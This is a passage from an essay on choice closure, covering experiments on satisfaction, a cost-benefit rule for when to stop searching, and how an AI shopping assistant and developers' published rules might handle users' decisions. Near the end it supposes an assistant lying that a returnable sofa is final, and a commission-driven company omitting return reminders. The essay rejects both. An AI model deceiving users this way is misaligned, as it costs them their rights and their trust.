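These effects are very large for an act as small as shutting a menu, and each group had only about 25 to 35 people. Gu also tested whether the act mattered more in some conditions than in others. If it didn't, differences as large as those Gu found would occur by chance about 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the experiment. Experiments this small should sometimes miss a real effect, so five narrowly significant results in a row suggest that the true effects are smaller than those in the table. The failure to replicate the hand-washing experiment is another reason for caution.

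If the effect is real, Ruth would gain very little from closure after choosing from a short list. An assistant that announced her decision was closed might not help her, because she would have to close it herself. The experimenters had also told everyone that they couldn't change their choice, so nobody knows whether shutting a menu helps someone who still has thirty days to return the item.

### Good results and disappointing ones

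Later experiments complicate this further. In *Seeking and Avoiding Choice Closure to Enhance Outcome Satisfaction*, Gu, Botti and Faro (2018) had 403 people pick one of twelve short animal videos, then showed them invented ratings that put their video above or below average. While the chosen video played, everyone could see a picture of all twelve. For half the people, labels marked which video they had selected and which they hadn't. A separate test had found that these labels made a choice feel more final.

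People who thought they had picked a poor video were more satisfied with the labels (7.65 out of 9, compared with 6.91 without them, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations). People who thought they had picked a good one were less satisfied with the labels (6.85 compared with 7.46, a difference of about 0.3). An experiment with chocolates found the same pattern. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that comparing a choice with the other options hurts when those options look better but is enjoyable when they look worse.

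They also asked people to predict the effect. In one experiment, 104 students chose a chocolate, learned that it had come near the top or bottom of the ratings, and said which of two web pages would leave them more satisfied. One page labelled the chocolates they hadn't chosen "rejected", and the other had no labels. Only about 25% of those with a low-rated chocolate, and 31% of those with a high-rated one, picked the page that had left people in their position more satisfied.

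Gu and colleagues think people are carrying over a habit from situations where it helps, since going over a bad choice can help someone choose better next time. In another experiment, they told some participants to imagine that they couldn't choose from the same chocolates again. Among these participants, the predictions of people with good results no longer differed from those of people with bad results. So a person who wants to keep thinking about a disappointing restaurant may have a good reason if she eats out every week, but less reason if she was only passing through town.

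The "poor" videos in these experiments were no worse than the others, and people who had supposedly picked one were just as satisfied on average as everyone else. The results therefore concern only mild disappointment, with nothing at stake. But they suggest a problem for the third position, because closure may please Ruth most when she has chosen badly, which is also when she might need to send the sofa back. So an assistant deciding whether to help her settle can't consider only what would make her feel better.

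### A rule for when to stop

One alternative is to compare what she might learn with what staying open costs her. As an illustration, she could keep a decision open for another day, week or month as long as

p × G > C

where p is the chance that she learns something in that time that changes her decision, and that she would have missed if she had stopped looking. G is how much better off the change would leave her, after the cost of making it. C is what staying open costs her in satisfaction, time and attention.

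Suppose Ruth is wondering about the colour of her sofa, which she has seen only on a screen. Daniel has another job offer and a week to answer, which he could use to talk to someone who works there. Maya has started taking a drug to prevent migraines, and her doctor has asked her to keep a diary for two months to see whether the drug works. All the numbers are invented.

| Decision, and what keeping it open involves | Chance of a change (p) | Gain from changing (G) | p × G | Cost (C) | Result |
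|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa colour: looking at it once in daylight | 15% | $100 | $15 | $5 | Keep open |
| Sofa colour: comparing colours for the rest of the month | 3% | $100 | $3 | $35 | Settle |
| Job offer: asking questions for a week | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 | $460 | Keep open |
| New job: reading job adverts in the first month | 1% | $3,000 | $30 | $200 | Settle |
| Migraine drug: keeping the diary | 35% | 20 migraine days avoided | 7 days | 1 day | Keep open |
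| Migraine drug: reading about other drugs every night | 1% | 20 migraine days avoided | 0.2 days | 3 days | Settle |

Ruth's $35 is $20 for her time and $15 for growing less fond of the grey. Someone who thinks Ruth is no better off for a fondness she talked herself into would leave out the $15, but the remaining $20 is still more than $3. Daniel's $460 is $300 for a week of calls and worry, plus $160 for a 2% risk of losing an offer worth $8,000 to him. The bother to Maya is measured as the number of extra migraine days she would accept to avoid it.

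Someone can stop looking for better options and still be ready to change a decision if it goes wrong. Maya should keep watching for signs that her drug isn't working, but she can stop her nightly search for other drugs unless her diary shows poor results. Ruth can settle on a colour and still return the sofa within the thirty days. If it hurts her back, she will notice without looking for faults.

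The answer also changes with time. Daniel should ask his questions before he accepts the job, because he will have less to gain from the answers afterwards. G falls to zero once an irreversible operation is over, so a patient who wants a second opinion has to get it beforehand. If Daniel is unhappy after a month in the new job, the chance that an advert would change his mind might rise to 20%. Reading adverts would then be worth $600 to him, and he should start looking again.

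The least reliable number is the loss of satisfaction, because the experiments measured it on rating scales that nobody can convert into dollars. This uncertainty matters less for large decisions. The cost of Daniel's week would have to be more than four times the estimate before he should stop asking questions. For small decisions, the estimate could easily be wrong, but a mistake would do little harm.

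### What the assistant would do

Suppose Ruth starts again with an assistant like this. Before it lists any sofas, it asks what would make one good enough for her to stop looking. She says it has to fit through her hallway, cost less than $900 and have a washable cover. Like the standard in the search model, hers is set in advance, before the assistant shows her any sofas that might lead her to raise it.

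The assistant then shows her four sofas side by side. Mogilner and colleagues' chocolate experiments are a reason to show them together, and the research on overload is a reason to keep the list short. It mentions that it found eleven others, so she can ask for them. It recommends one of the four, explains why, and points out its worst fault, that the fabric shows dog hair. But it leaves the choice to her, since Sharot's experiment suggests she will grow fonder of a sofa she feels she picked herself.

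When she chooses the grey two-seater, the assistant confirms her choice and the last date for returns only once, because repeating them could worsen the doubts of someone like Tom. It gives her a button to hide the other three sofas. It doesn't ask whether she is sure, because that could create a doubt she didn't have.

After that, the assistant stops suggesting sofas. If she asks about lamps the next day, it answers without mentioning the sofa. It should bring the sofa up again only if it learns something that could matter to her, such as a safety recall, but not normally the release of a newer model.

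One reminder, five days before the return period ends, might also be worthwhile if the assistant asks only whether anything is wrong with the sofa. In the earlier example, the right to return a painful sofa was worth $105 to Ruth, but only half that if she got round to using it half the time. A reminder that made her act every time would therefore be worth $52.50 to her. Showing her other sofas in the same message would add to the drawbacks without making her more likely to notice a bad back.

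With Daniel, the assistant would do nearly the opposite for a week. It could suggest that he ask when people actually go home, and it shouldn't congratulate him on his new job before he has heard the answer. After he accepts, it could offer to set a date, perhaps three months away, to review how the job is going. That would let him stop thinking about the decision until then without settling it for good.

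Some people would not want help settling. Shiner's maximisers were happier with a poster they could exchange, and Ruth might just enjoy looking at sofas. The assistant should therefore make this help easy to turn off.

Nobody appears to have tested this sequence on people who use an AI assistant. A trial could give half of a shopping assistant's users a version that follows the sequence and the other half the usual version, then ask both groups months later how much they like their purchases and how well the purchases suit them. It should also count how many people with a faulty product returned it in time. If the new version made people happier but led more of them to keep faulty products, it would have helped some people settle when they should have returned what they bought.

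### Who decides when to stop

Ruth sets the standard herself and can see the other eleven sofas by asking, so the assistant isn't being paternalistic, though some people will feel that it is deciding when she has looked at enough. It would be paternalistic if it refused to show her more or made her explain why she wanted to see them. An assistant that ends every reply by offering more options also influences her, in a way she didn't choose.

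The objection is stronger when she doesn't notice the influence. Gu and colleagues point out that outsiders can trigger closure without people being aware of it. A company that quietly faded out the rejected sofas to make customers more content would be managing their feelings without asking them. A button labeled with its purpose avoids this, but it might work less well, since people in the closure experiments didn't know what the lids and menus were for.

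Another objection is that users ask to keep decisions open. Their requests are poor evidence of how satisfied they will be, especially since people in the 2018 experiments often predicted the opposite of closure's actual effect. But satisfaction isn't all they want. Someone who asks for another cover letter usually wants a better one, and the assistant should write it. The case for restraint applies to offers the user didn't request.

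The worry that closure can entrench a mistake is harder to answer. If the 2018 results hold, closure makes people more content with a choice that has turned out badly. Someone who has settled may also stop mentioning the problems that would lead the assistant to reopen the decision. If Daniel had told an assistant he was done thinking about the call centre, he might never have mentioned the unpaid evenings.

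Review dates and reminders help with this, but they depend on Daniel answering honestly when he may have persuaded himself that all is well. A specific question would work better than a general one. He could truthfully say that he likes his job, but if the assistant asks how many unpaid hours he worked last week, he has to count them. Even so, this objection seems strong enough that an assistant shouldn't, by default, encourage people to treat decisions about jobs, relationships or health as settled, though it can do so more freely for purchases such as sofas and kettles.

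Finally, an assistant could make people more satisfied by lying. If Gilbert and Ebert are right, telling Ruth that her sofa is non-returnable would make her like it more. But she would also lose the chance to return a sofa that hurt her back, and she would have good reason not to trust the assistant again. The assistant must not call a reversible choice final, and it shouldn't imply that it is final by leaving out the return date.

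An assistant can truthfully tell someone who has bought a sofa that she has until the thirtieth to return it and needn't think about it unless something is wrong. Whether this gives her any of the benefit of a final sale is unknown. If she wants the choice to feel more final, she can knowingly give something up, for example by throwing away the packaging or telling the assistant not to mention sofas again.

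### What developers promise

The main developers' published rules are broadly compatible with this approach. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution* how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They hope people will return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Ruth would probably endorse relying on an assistant to narrow fifteen sofas down to four. She would be less likely to endorse an evening message that made her doubt the sofa she bought.

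Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. They don't treat a single answer as always best, and suggest that someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several to choose from.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The Spec's guidance on side effects also encourages models to favour reversible actions, which fits the third position quite well. An assistant that buys a sofa for Ruth should prefer a shop that takes returns, even if it never brings up sofas again.

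In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

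Concern for human agency could support either keeping a decision open or helping someone settle it. More alternatives give Ruth more to choose from, but helping her stick to her own standard also strengthens her ability to choose. It is more useful to consider what she would endorse on reflection, though an assistant has to guess this unless it asks her.

OpenAI also says that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and that its models don't yet fully follow it. A model could end its replies without offering anything further while a separate feature sent Ruth suggestions in the evening. To find out whether a company helps people settle, someone would have to examine its notifications and home page as well as its model's answers.

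Whether a company benefits from keeping decisions open depends partly on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising generally earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to keep decisions open. One that charges for each use earns more when Ruth asks for another list. With a flat monthly fee, each extra list uses computing power and brings in no direct revenue, though the company may still want her to make a habit of coming back. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which they say the company needs for its mission.

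A company that takes a commission on sales may want Ruth to settle too soon. It earns nothing while she is still comparing sofas, and it may lose the commission if she returns one. It could adopt all the behaviour described here, from the short list to the silence afterwards, except the reminder that she has five days left to return the sofa.
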